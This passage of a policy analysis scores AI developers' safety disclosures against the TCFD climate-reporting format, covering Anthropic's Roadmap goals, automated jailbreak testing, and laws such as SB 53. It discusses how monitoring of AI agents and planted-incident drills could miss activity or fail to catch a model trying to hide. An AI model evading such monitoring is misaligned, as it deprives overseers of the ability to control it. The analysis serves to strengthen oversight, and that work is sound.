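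Developers could still agree on narrower measures without combining them into a total. An outside body could run the same cyber test on every developer's strongest model, with the same tools and time, once with safeguards on and once with them off. Developers could also report the share of internal agent activity they monitor and their median time to detect a planted failure. Readers could then see whether a developer's monitoring had worsened since last year or lagged well behind a competitor's, though they still couldn't calculate its total risk.

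The usual objection is that companies will game any measure they have to publish. A developer could train a model on tasks that resemble the test, or monitor large amounts of harmless activity to raise its percentage. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to keep its estimate below 2. This is speculation, and a threshold that led a company to release a less dangerous model would arguably be working. It would be less reassuring if staff kept using the stronger version internally and the company reported only on the weaker one.

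The risk that developers will game the tests is a good reason to keep some test tasks secret, replace them regularly and have outsiders run them. It is a weaker reason to publish nothing, since developers already choose their own tests and decide which results to report.

### The Metrics scores

These scores are provisional minimums.

| Developer | Metrics (a), measures used to judge risk | Metrics (b), common measurements |
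|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **3.** It reports test results for Mythos 5.2 and an estimate of how fast its capabilities are improving. | **1.** It reports a result on ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses, but not under conditions known to be the same. |
| OpenAI | **3.** It reports Astra's results on cyber tests and on staying within permitted limits. | **1.** It reports a result on ExploitGym, with the same limitation. |
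| Google DeepMind | **2.** Google reports scores for Gemini 4 Argon, but thezvi often could not interpret them. | **0.** No result on a shared safety test found. |

One clear safety result in Google's 217 pages would raise its figure from 2 to 3, and a score on a shared test would replace the figure of 0.

The scores of 1 for Anthropic and OpenAI are disputable, because an exact ExploitGym score is more specific than a statement "in general terms". A coder who applied the scale literally would give both companies a 3. They get a 1 here because Metrics (b) covers results that readers can compare, and so far the two companies' results share little beyond the name of the test. The ExploitGym figures also cover only released models, not internal ones or the products other people build. The financial notes are blank for all six scores.

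## What targets the documents set

Metrics (c) covers a company's targets for catastrophic risk and its performance against them. The share of agent activity that Anthropic monitors is a metric, and it would become a target if Anthropic also said how high the share should be by a certain date.

### The test of a target

Five questions show whether a statement is a target that readers can check:

- What will the company measure?
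- What is the figure or situation now?
- By what date should it change?
- Which models, products or parts of the company does it cover?
- Did the company later report the result?

Suppose an oil company promises to cut emissions from its own operations to 40 percent below their 2020 level by 2030. The promise has a measure, a starting point, a date and a scope, so readers can use the 2030 result to tell whether the company kept it.

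A conditional promise has a trigger instead of a date. For example, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses if its models reach the threshold for new weapons. Such promises belong under Risk management (b), and they can be more useful than targets because they link safeguards to the danger rather than to a date. But the company usually decides whether the trigger has occurred, which can be difficult. Anthropic built its first policy on such promises and later found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could sometimes tell that a model was close to a threshold, but not whether the model had crossed it.

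An intention is weaker than a target because it lacks a measure, a date or both. For example, Anthropic says it will publish more of its thinking on alignment goals "in the future", but without a date, nobody can show that it is late.

### The five goals on Anthropic's Roadmap

The latest version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, dated 19 October 2026, lists five goals (Anthropic, 2026). None was due by the cut-off date of 1 December, so the table covers everything except results.

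| Goal | Date | Measure | Starting point | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Not stated | Internal systems, including data centres |
| Safeguards: automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | "Effective" investigations with little or no human involvement | Not stated | At first, possible cyberattacks through some products |
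| Several areas: "eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of critical work, analysed by AI | Not stated | Internal AI development |
| Policy: a proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Published or not | No proposal yet | Evaluators' funding, access and independence |
| Policy: a framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | A proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one | No proposal yet | Options for policymakers |

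These entries follow Anthropic's summary of each goal, and the details beneath the summaries may fill some gaps. Reviewing the original Roadmap in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi noted that the security goal came with many details.

A more basic problem with the security goal is that Anthropic aims to complete only a strong majority of the improvements on its list, even though it explains that security depends on the weakest link. An attacker needs just one remaining gap. A better measure would separate the improvements Anthropic must finish from those it can postpone.

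The target for investigations lacks a definition of "effective". Anthropic could run the system on 50 attacks that its staff have already investigated and count how often it reaches the same conclusion as they did.

The two policy goals are the easiest to check, but they measure whether Anthropic publishes a document, not whether any government acts on it. Anthropic can meet the goal on pace even by explaining why it decided against a proposal, so it fails only if it publishes nothing. That target is undemanding, though it may be a sensible way to handle a question Anthropic hasn't settled.

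Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the Roadmap to contain concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but the Roadmap sets no goal for alignment. Since 19 October, the alignment entry has contained only a conditional promise to publish changes to Claude's constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on those changes. The constitution describes the character and principles that Anthropic wants its models to have. "Eyes on everything" partly fills the gap, since it includes watching for bad behaviour by AI models inside the company.

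### What happened to the earlier goals

The Roadmap started with eight goals in February 2026. Three are still active, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the other five.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April, with two projects |
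| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had achieved the first two goals in the table. Both were small steps that it had been highly confident of completing. The data retention report is internal, so outsiders can't judge how good it is. Anthropic had also promised either to set a new goal within six weeks of finishing the report or to announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, because it had already begun a major project on data retention and thought another dated goal would add little. Anthropic kept its promise, but it gave readers no date for the project, which matters more than the first two goals.

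The two moonshot projects then got their own goals. In one, Anthropic would explore how its research could run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. It would list the components it needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to put more resources into the broader security goal. Anthropic (2026) also misprinted the new date as 15 September in the May version of the Roadmap and corrected the error in July.

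In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the main parts of this project. It had built prototypes and listed the necessary controls, but it had not focused on matching physical security. The public update contains no cost estimate or timeline. The work may still have been worthwhile. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

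The other project was to develop a way to check that an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its production systems and considers this goal achieved.

It is less clear when Anthropic met the policymakers' goal. On 8 July, a week after the deadline, Anthropic announced that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal, but the entry doesn't give the date it was met.

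### The jailbreak goal and the constitution goal

Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers to look for jailbreaks. The most demanding goal Anthropic has completed was to develop an internal method that at least matched the combined abilities of the programme's participants.

It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions, testing each question against three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

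This goal passes all five parts of the test, and none of the other completed goals measured performance against a benchmark in this way. But Anthropic had set out to test filters against both chemical and biological weapons, and it reported a comparison only for biological ones. It also compared the system with the best submission on each question, not with all the participants together. If 50 people each found a different minor weakness, the system could beat the best of them and still miss most of what they found. Anthropic judged that its own findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set. In October it still planned to publish a fuller account.

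Anthropic's record on its constitution goal is mixed. It kept the public text up to date, used interpretability research (which studies what happens inside a model) in its assessments, and reported the results. It also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned, but it did this "not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic labelled the whole goal "retired", although it missed this part in the ordinary sense of the word.

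The goal also included regularly checking training data for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. That seems reasonable, though the check may have found nothing new because it was a poor one.

Anthropic loosened one deadline. It originally had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish changes to the constitution. Since July, the 90 days have started when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it could give the company much longer to publish, because training and testing come before deployment.

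The policy requires each Risk Report to cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic failed to meet. The February report had a section on Roadmap progress, but the goals were only days old then. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will be a good test of whether Anthropic grades itself honestly, which would mean counting the limited alignment testing as a missed goal.

### Public goals without a penalty

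Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says in its policy that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. The delay to the isolated-network project fits this rule if Anthropic found a better use for its resources, but outsiders have only the company's word that it did.

Anthropic argues that a public deadline gets people in different departments to work together on something that might otherwise lose out to commercial work. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals. A company that must keep every promise has a strong reason to promise only what is easy, especially in research, where even a well-run project can fail. GovAI adds that concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic.

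thezvi calls the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He has no objection in principle to aspirational goals alongside firm commitments, but he doesn't think the policy contains any firm ones. GovAI's objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

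The record so far supports both views. Binding goals might have forced Anthropic to keep running a check it considered useless. But because the goals weren't binding, Anthropic was also able to drop its only alignment goal two months after raising its rating for misalignment risk, without naming a replacement or saying when it would set one.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals. This would be a good compromise, because a company can control its effort even when it can't control the result. If Anthropic kept a promise to have 30 people work on a research problem for a year, and they didn't solve it, readers would at least know that neglect wasn't the reason.

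### Dates for capabilities and dates for safety

In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target for what its models can do, so it doesn't count under Metrics (c). Such a system may also reach the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI may be working towards a threshold it also monitors as a warning.

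The framework's requirement for safeguards at that level is a conditional promise, and would be a strong one if OpenAI applied it strictly. But it doesn't specify for staff or the public what must be ready by a given date, such as the end of 2027. Without a deadline, safety work can't visibly fall behind schedule as the automated researcher can, so it will tend to get lower priority when resources are short.

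It is unclear whether OpenAI has set a matching safety target. The closest known candidate is the framework for safety cases that it said in September it was working on, but that statement alone is only an intention. To turn it into a target, OpenAI could promise that by September 2027 outside reviewers will have examined a full safety case for training the automated researcher, and that it will push back the March 2028 date if they find serious gaps.

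Anthropic has gone further towards linking its safety goals to its forecast of AI capabilities. In the Roadmap, it calls it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have achieved most of its safety goals by then.

Anthropic met the threshold slightly early, telling investors in November 2026 that it had done so. By then it had completed the goals on jailbreaks and policy, and most of the moonshot work. The alignment goal no longer existed, and the goals on automated investigations and "eyes on everything" were not due until January.

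Anthropic could fairly say it had achieved most of the goals it listed. However, "eyes on everything" is probably the most important goal for this threshold, because automated research happens inside the company. Anthropic could meet that goal on time in January and still be too late to address the risk. A target for a fast-moving risk should therefore fall due on a set date or when a capability threshold is reached, whichever comes first.

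### A checkable version of "eyes on everything"

This goal's full name begins with "Moving toward", so almost any progress would arguably count as success. The right-hand column shows how Anthropic could make the goal checkable. All the percentages in that column are invented.

| Part of the test | Anthropic's summary | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Comprehensive central records, analysed by AI | Record 99% of AI agents' actions, and get 90% of planted incidents to a human reviewer within an hour |
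| Starting point | Not stated | 80% of actions recorded and 40% of planted incidents caught, on 1 October 2026 |
| Date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, or before the company next deploys a more capable model internally, if that is sooner |
| Scope | "Critical" development activities | Every system where an agent can change code, training data or model weights |
| Result | Updates on the Roadmap | Both figures published by 31 January 2027, whether or not the company succeeds |

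A planted incident is a drill in which staff have an agent do something forbidden in a safe setting, without warning the reviewers, to see whether anyone notices.

The company could miss even this target while reporting that it had met it. Suppose agents take 1 million actions a day on the systems in the company's inventory, and the company records 990,000 of them and reports 99 percent. But the inventory omits an old testing platform that staff have forgotten, where agents take another 200,000 actions a day and nobody records any. The true share is 990,000 out of 1.2 million, or 82.5 percent, barely better than the starting point.

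The filter failure that The Next Web reported came from a similar mistake. Anthropic had overlooked its contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an inventory like this one could easily have left them out.

The drills could also mislead. If staff plant 90 obvious incidents and 10 subtle ones, a monitoring system that catches only the obvious ones still scores 90 percent. The subtle ones are the best guide to how the system would handle a model that was trying to hide.

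An outside checker could reduce both problems. It could compare the company's records with the total computing power the company pays for, which should reveal a large unlisted platform. It could also design the drills itself and publish a separate result for each type of drill. The target would then be harder to meet, and the company might report a lower number than a less careful competitor.

### The Metrics (c) scores

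Anthropic's score is a provisional minimum. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no score because their documents have not yet been searched for safety targets. A 0 would mean that a search had found none.

| Developer | Metrics (c), targets and performance against them |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **3.** It set a dated goal for finding jailbreaks and reported in October 2026 that it had achieved it early. |
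| OpenAI | **Not scored.** Its March 2028 date is for a capability. Its documents still need a search for safety targets. |
| Google DeepMind | **Not scored.** Its rules for releasing models at a capability level are conditional promises. Its documents still need a search for safety targets. |

Anthropic gets a 3 because it reported a specific jailbreak result against a goal it had published eight months earlier. A second coder could give it a 2 because that result covers only biological weapons. The score depends on the best passage, so it doesn't reflect the missing alignment goal or the vague wording of several other goals. The financial note is blank because Anthropic doesn't say what failing to meet a goal would cost the company.

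## The completed table and what a four-part report would add

Anthropic now has a score for each of the eleven items. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each missing one score, because their documents still need to be searched for safety targets.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a), the board | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Governance (b), management | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy (a), risks over time | 2 | 1 | 1 |
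| Strategy (b), effects on the business | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Strategy (c), resilience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk management (a), assessing risks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk management (b), managing risks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Risk management (c), links to other risks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Metrics and targets (a), measures used | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Metrics and targets (b), common measurements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metrics and targets (c), targets | 3 | Not scored | Not scored |

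All 31 scores remain provisional minimums.

### Three ways of counting

The totals below leave out the item on targets, so that each developer has ten scores and a maximum of 30.

| Pillar | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 56% |
| Strategy | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 52% |
| Risk management | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 74% |
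| Metrics (a) and (b) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 56% |
| Total | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 60% |

Adding up the scores treats every step on the scale as equally valuable, which is doubtful. A company moves from 2 to 3 by reporting what it did, which is probably more useful to a reader than a vague statement where there was nothing before. The next table therefore counts the scores in two other ways, one stricter and one looser.

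| | Only a 3 counts | A 1 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| OpenAI | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Governance | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Strategy | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Risk management | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Metrics (a) and (b) | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Risk management has the best coverage in the totals and under the strict rule. Almost every score passes under the loose rule, so that rule doesn't distinguish between the pillars.

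Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the totals, but the two companies tie under both other rules. The point comes from Strategy (a), where a second coder could reasonably lower Anthropic's 2 to a 1.

Google DeepMind ranks last under all three rules. Under the loose rule, only one 0 separates it from the next developer, and it got that 0 because nobody has found a result for it on a shared safety test.

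Governance looks average at 56 percent, but the strict rule also shows that no developer scores a 3 there, because none reports what its board or a named manager decided. All three developers pass on resilience under the loose rule, yet none has tested its strategy against any alternative future.

Several scores depend on disputable readings of a passage. If a second coder settled every dispute with a clear alternative score against the developer, the totals would be 19 for Anthropic, 19 for OpenAI and 12 for Google DeepMind. If the coder settled them all in the developer's favour, the totals would be 25, 23 and 15. OpenAI's 3 for Strategy (b) is also uncertain, because the passage behind it would fit risk management equally well. But even without those three points, OpenAI's lowest total would be 16, still above Google DeepMind's highest.

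These ranges cover only disputes about known passages, and Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon may contain better ones.

### What fitted none of the pillars

The remainder contains five main kinds of passage:

- scores on general benchmarks, such as OpenAI's results on medical conversations
- discussions of model welfare
- arguments that the benefits of a company's work justify its risks, which fill much of Anthropic's section on staying at the frontier
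- recommendations to governments or to the whole industry
- findings by outside reviewers

Nobody has yet split every document into passages and counted them, so the size of the remainder is unknown. It is probably largest for system cards, because developers use them to report a model's general abilities as well as its dangers, and smallest for the standing policies. A report built on the four pillars could therefore replace some of the company-wide documents, but it would have to draw on system cards rather than replace them.

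The outside findings are the most valuable part of the remainder. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 don't directly affect a coverage score, but both would change how much a careful reader trusts Anthropic's ratings.

### A contents page

The contents page below follows the eleven items and adds an appendix for outside findings. The last column shows the work Anthropic would have to do. "Copy" means one existing document contains nearly all the material, "gather" means the material is spread over several documents, and "write" means Anthropic has not published it.

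| Section | Contents | Work for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Governance** | | |
| 1.1 The board's year | How the board learns about risks, what it reviewed and what it changed | Copy the rules, write the rest |
| 1.2 Who approved what | The officers responsible, and their decision on each major model | Copy the roles, write the decisions |
| **2. Strategy** | | |
| 2.1 Risks by period | Risks expected within two years, in two to five years, and later | Gather the risks, write the periods |
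| 2.2 Changes of plan | Models delayed, restricted or withdrawn, and the rough cost | Gather the decisions, write the costs |
| 2.3 The plan in other futures | At least three futures, one of them severe | Write |
| **3. Risk management** | | |
| 3.1 Assessments | Threat models, thresholds and ratings, with every change since the last edition | Copy |
| 3.2 Safeguards and failures | Main protections, incidents and repairs | Gather |
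| 3.3 Links to other risks | Legal exposure, insurance and financial planning | Write |
| **4. Metrics and targets** | | |
| 4.1 Main measures | About ten figures, each beside the previous one | Gather |
| 4.2 Shared tests | Results on tests that other developers also took | Write, once developers agree on the tests |
| 4.3 Targets | Every target, including those missed or dropped | Copy |
| **Appendix: outside findings** | Reviewers' conclusions in their own words, and the company's replies | Gather |

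The other two companies would have more to do. OpenAI has no company-wide assessment to copy into section 3.1, so it would have to assemble one from its announcements and system cards. Google DeepMind would first have to name the people and bodies in Part 1.

Much of the new writing would be short. Larkfield, the invented developer from the resilience example, could write in section 1.1:

> The board's safety committee met five times. In March it received the risk assessment for our new model two weeks before release. It asked for a second cyber test, which delayed the release by nine days.

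These three sentences would earn a 3 for Governance (a), a score no real developer has received. They also contain nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

With a four-part report, OpenAI would have to reconcile its separate documents instead of leaving that work to readers. Someone who wanted to understand how OpenAI handled Astra in 2026 had to read the Preparedness Framework, *Path to Astra*, the system card, the technical report on the Hugging Face breach and the November post on frontier risk, and then work out which parts of the oldest document still applied.

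A fixed list of sections would also expose omissions. At present, a developer can leave out resilience without the omission being visible in its report. If section 2.3, on resilience, appeared every year, the developer would have to fill it in or visibly leave it empty.

A four-part report could be less useful if it were too long. Partnership on AI warns companies that long disclosures can obscure important information, and thinks few readers want long descriptions of internal structures. A 40-page report with links to the detailed documents would probably be more useful than another 200 pages.

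### What the law already requires

Developers already have legal duties to publish some of this material, so a four-part report would add less new information than its contents page suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has the most detailed provisions of the US state laws. It defines a frontier developer as one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

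These large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

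The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories send a model report to the EU's AI Office before they put one of their most capable models on the market. The table matches the contents required in California and the EU to the eleven items.

| Item | California's SB 53 | EU model report |
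|---|---|---|
| Governance (a) | Nothing on the board | Nothing on the board |
| Governance (b) | Internal governance, and reviews before release or extensive internal use | How the company decided to go ahead |
| Strategy (a) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strategy (b) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strategy (c) | Nothing | When the reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, but no test of the company's plan |
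| Risk management (a) | Thresholds and assessments | How the company identified and analysed risks |
| Risk management (b) | Safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Safeguards |
| Risk management (c) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metrics and targets (a) | Results in summary, with no particular figures | Test results |
| Metrics and targets (b) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metrics and targets (c) | Nothing | Nothing |

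SB 53 therefore covers four of the eleven items, some of them only in part. The EU model report covers the same four and also touches on Strategy (c). The code adds a little to Strategy (a) by requiring signatories to write a separate safety framework that estimates when their models will reach the next level of risk. However, companies send both documents to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, where these are needed.

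Some of the Californian material is confidential too. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A four-part report that covered internal use would therefore give readers information that only officials are now sure to receive.

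California also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does. The law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could follow its own policy and still have to tell California about a risk that the policy doesn't cover.

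New York has largely followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the amendment brings the act closer to California's SB 53, and that both laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

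The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In May, Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, which is about $3 million every 34 minutes. The embarrassment of a violation would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework that developers must publish covers much the same ground as California's, including internal governance and risks from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois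 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Legal duties mostly cover the topics on which developers' documents are already strongest. In the ten-item comparison, seven of the nine scores of 3 are for items that SB 53 covers at least in part. The law does not fully explain those scores, because California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A four-part report would therefore add most on the board, strategy, resilience, shared tests and targets, which no law described here requires developers to report on publicly.

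SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives readers some protection, but it may also encourage lawyers to replace precise promises with vague ones that are hard to break, such as a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

### How the format did in climate reporting

Companies have used the TCFD's format since 2017, so there is some evidence of how it works. The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* used software to search the reports of 1,365 large companies for information that matched each of the eleven items.

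| Item | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (a), the board | 39% | 64% |
| Governance (b), management | 23% | 44% |
| Strategy (a), risks and opportunities | 36% | 62% |
| Strategy (b), effects on the business | 26% | 43% |
| Strategy (c), resilience | 4% | 11% |
| Risk management (a), assessing risks | 14% | 36% |
| Risk management (b), managing risks | 19% | 39% |
| Risk management (c), links to other risks | 11% | 25% |
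| Metrics and targets (a), measures used | 58% | 71% |
| Metrics and targets (b), emissions | 50% | 66% |
| Metrics and targets (c), targets | 42% | 66% |

The average company covered 3.2 of the eleven items in 2020 and 5.3 in 2022. Only 4 percent covered all eleven in 2022, five years after the recommendations came out. An AI developer that adopted the format would probably need several editions to cover every item.

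Resilience was the least disclosed item in every year. In a separate survey of over 200 companies, nearly 90 percent called it somewhat or very difficult to disclose. European companies disclosed it much more often than North American ones, at 24 percent against 6. AI developers are weak on an item that most companies find hard, even though those companies can draw on decades of climate science and a temperature goal agreed by governments.

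Otherwise the climate pattern is nearly the reverse of the AI developers'. Companies reported metrics most often, and risk management was among their weakest areas. This makes sense because companies could report emissions in a standard unit, while AI developers have no such unit and wrote their frameworks to manage risk. Among the eight industries, banks and insurers disclosed the most about risk management, which the TCFD attributes to pressure from financial regulators. AI laws that focus on risk management may likewise keep developers' reporting strong in that area but do little to improve it in the other pillars.

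The software detected matching content without assessing its quality, so its test is closest to the loose rule, under which a score of 1 is enough. The three AI developers score far above 5.3 items under that rule, but the comparison is unfair because their scores come from a close reading of many documents against questions translated to suit them.

Companies also mostly ignored the Task Force's advice to publish in their financial filings. In 2022 they were four times as likely to put the information in sustainability and annual reports as in those filings. A separate safety report would therefore follow common practice but not the TCFD's advice.

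### Whether disclosure changed what companies did

More disclosure is useful only if it changes decisions, by the companies or by those who deal with them. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to report their emissions. One of the better studies of disclosure's effects, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021), compared these companies with similar European ones that had no such requirement. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

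That is encouraging, but the rule concerned a single, comparable number, so investors and campaigners could see who was doing badly and press them to improve. AI developers have no equivalent, though the shared tests in section 4.2 would come closest. The study supports compulsory shared measurements much more than it supports the four-part format as a whole.

The evidence on voluntary reporting is less favourable. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler and colleagues trained a language model on climate disclosures and used it to analyse reports by companies that supported the TCFD. They concluded that much of this support was just talk, and that the companies mainly reported information of little importance to investors. They recommended making disclosure compulsory.

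Accountants and regulators had similar worries. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2023) found that the quality of climate disclosures was rising, but too slowly to make a measurable difference. Only 26 percent of the companies it examined quantified the effects of climate risk in their financial statements. EY sells advice on such reports, so it has an interest in finding them inadequate. However, the Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) also describes a risk that companies will highlight only good news.

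A voluntary four-part report on AI would probably go the same way at first, with developers filling the sections for which they had good material and writing general statements in the rest. The score of 1 is for such statements, which a reader would miss by counting every section that contained text.

### Objections to the four-part format

Some critics will object that a format designed for investors neglects everyone else. Tomei, Jain and Franklin make the case for using markets to govern AI in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), and their formula for the value of an investment shows how this could happen:

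risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × variability of return)

Suppose two AI models each have an expected return of $10 billion that varies by about $4 billion, and an investor's risk aversion is 0.5. Each is worth 10 − (0.5 × 4) = $8 billion to that investor, even if one is far more dangerous to the public. The danger changes the result only if the company would have to pay for the harm. Tomei and colleagues accept that harm to others is missing from the expected return unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

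The coverage scores avoid this problem because they are based mainly on questions about harm to the public, and the report could take the same focus. Where the two interests differ, as in section 2.2, the company could write one paragraph on what a delay meant for public safety and another on what it cost. It would also help to publish the report separately from the accounts. Partnership on AI lists civil society and labour groups as the main readers of voluntary AI reports, whereas securities filings are mainly for investors, regulators and insurers.

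A yearly report would also be slow. A report on 2025 that came out in March 2026 would have missed Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for automated research. Readers would have had to wait for the next edition, in March 2027, to read about them.

So the parts need different timetables. A yearly account is enough for boards, strategies and targets, which change slowly, but risk assessments and the main measures need an update at least every six months. Incidents need faster reporting. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A yearly edition would help readers compare periods, but it would come too late to warn them about incidents.

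The climate standards that followed the TCFD's recommendations let companies leave out figures for earlier periods and emissions from the rest of their supply chain in their first year of reporting. An AI developer's first four-part report could similarly omit earlier figures and the products that other companies build on its models, and give a date for adding them.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because some security details would help thieves and some research details would help competitors go faster. SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions, which developers could apply to the whole report. A company that removes something must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have redacted the caveats on six of its security measures in August, but readers might have learned what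 kind of weakness the caveats concerned.

Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a compromise, in which an independent examiner sees the sensitive material and the public sees the conclusion. This works only if the examiner can publish and explain an unwelcome conclusion. METR, for example, could publish its estimate of Anthropic's speedup, but readers had little way to check it because of the redactions.

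The format also makes weak evidence look respectable. None of the TCFD's eleven items covers outside verification. The Task Force expected companies to put these disclosures through much the same internal checks as their accounts, but an AI developer's internal checks are part of what readers want to assess. A risk rating can therefore score 3 because it is specific and recent, even if the tests behind it were poor.

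The appendix of outside findings is a partial answer, and it would work better with a short note on the evidence beside each important conclusion. For the February rating of automated research, the note could have read: "Very low. Most automated tests are now too easy to be informative, so we relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agrees with the rating but finds our evidence inadequate." This note is less reassuring than the rating alone, and a developer would be reluctant to write it voluntarily.

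The audits in Illinois may eventually make some of this public, but they will check compliance, not whether a risk assessment is right. Climate reporting has a related difficulty, because forward-looking and uncertain information poses new challenges for auditors, according to the Financial Stability Board.

An ordinary auditor could confirm that Anthropic had counted its survey answers correctly and never notice that the lowest option was too broad to be informative. METR noticed this because it designs and runs such evaluations itself. Developers would need reviewers with that kind of experience as well as auditors.
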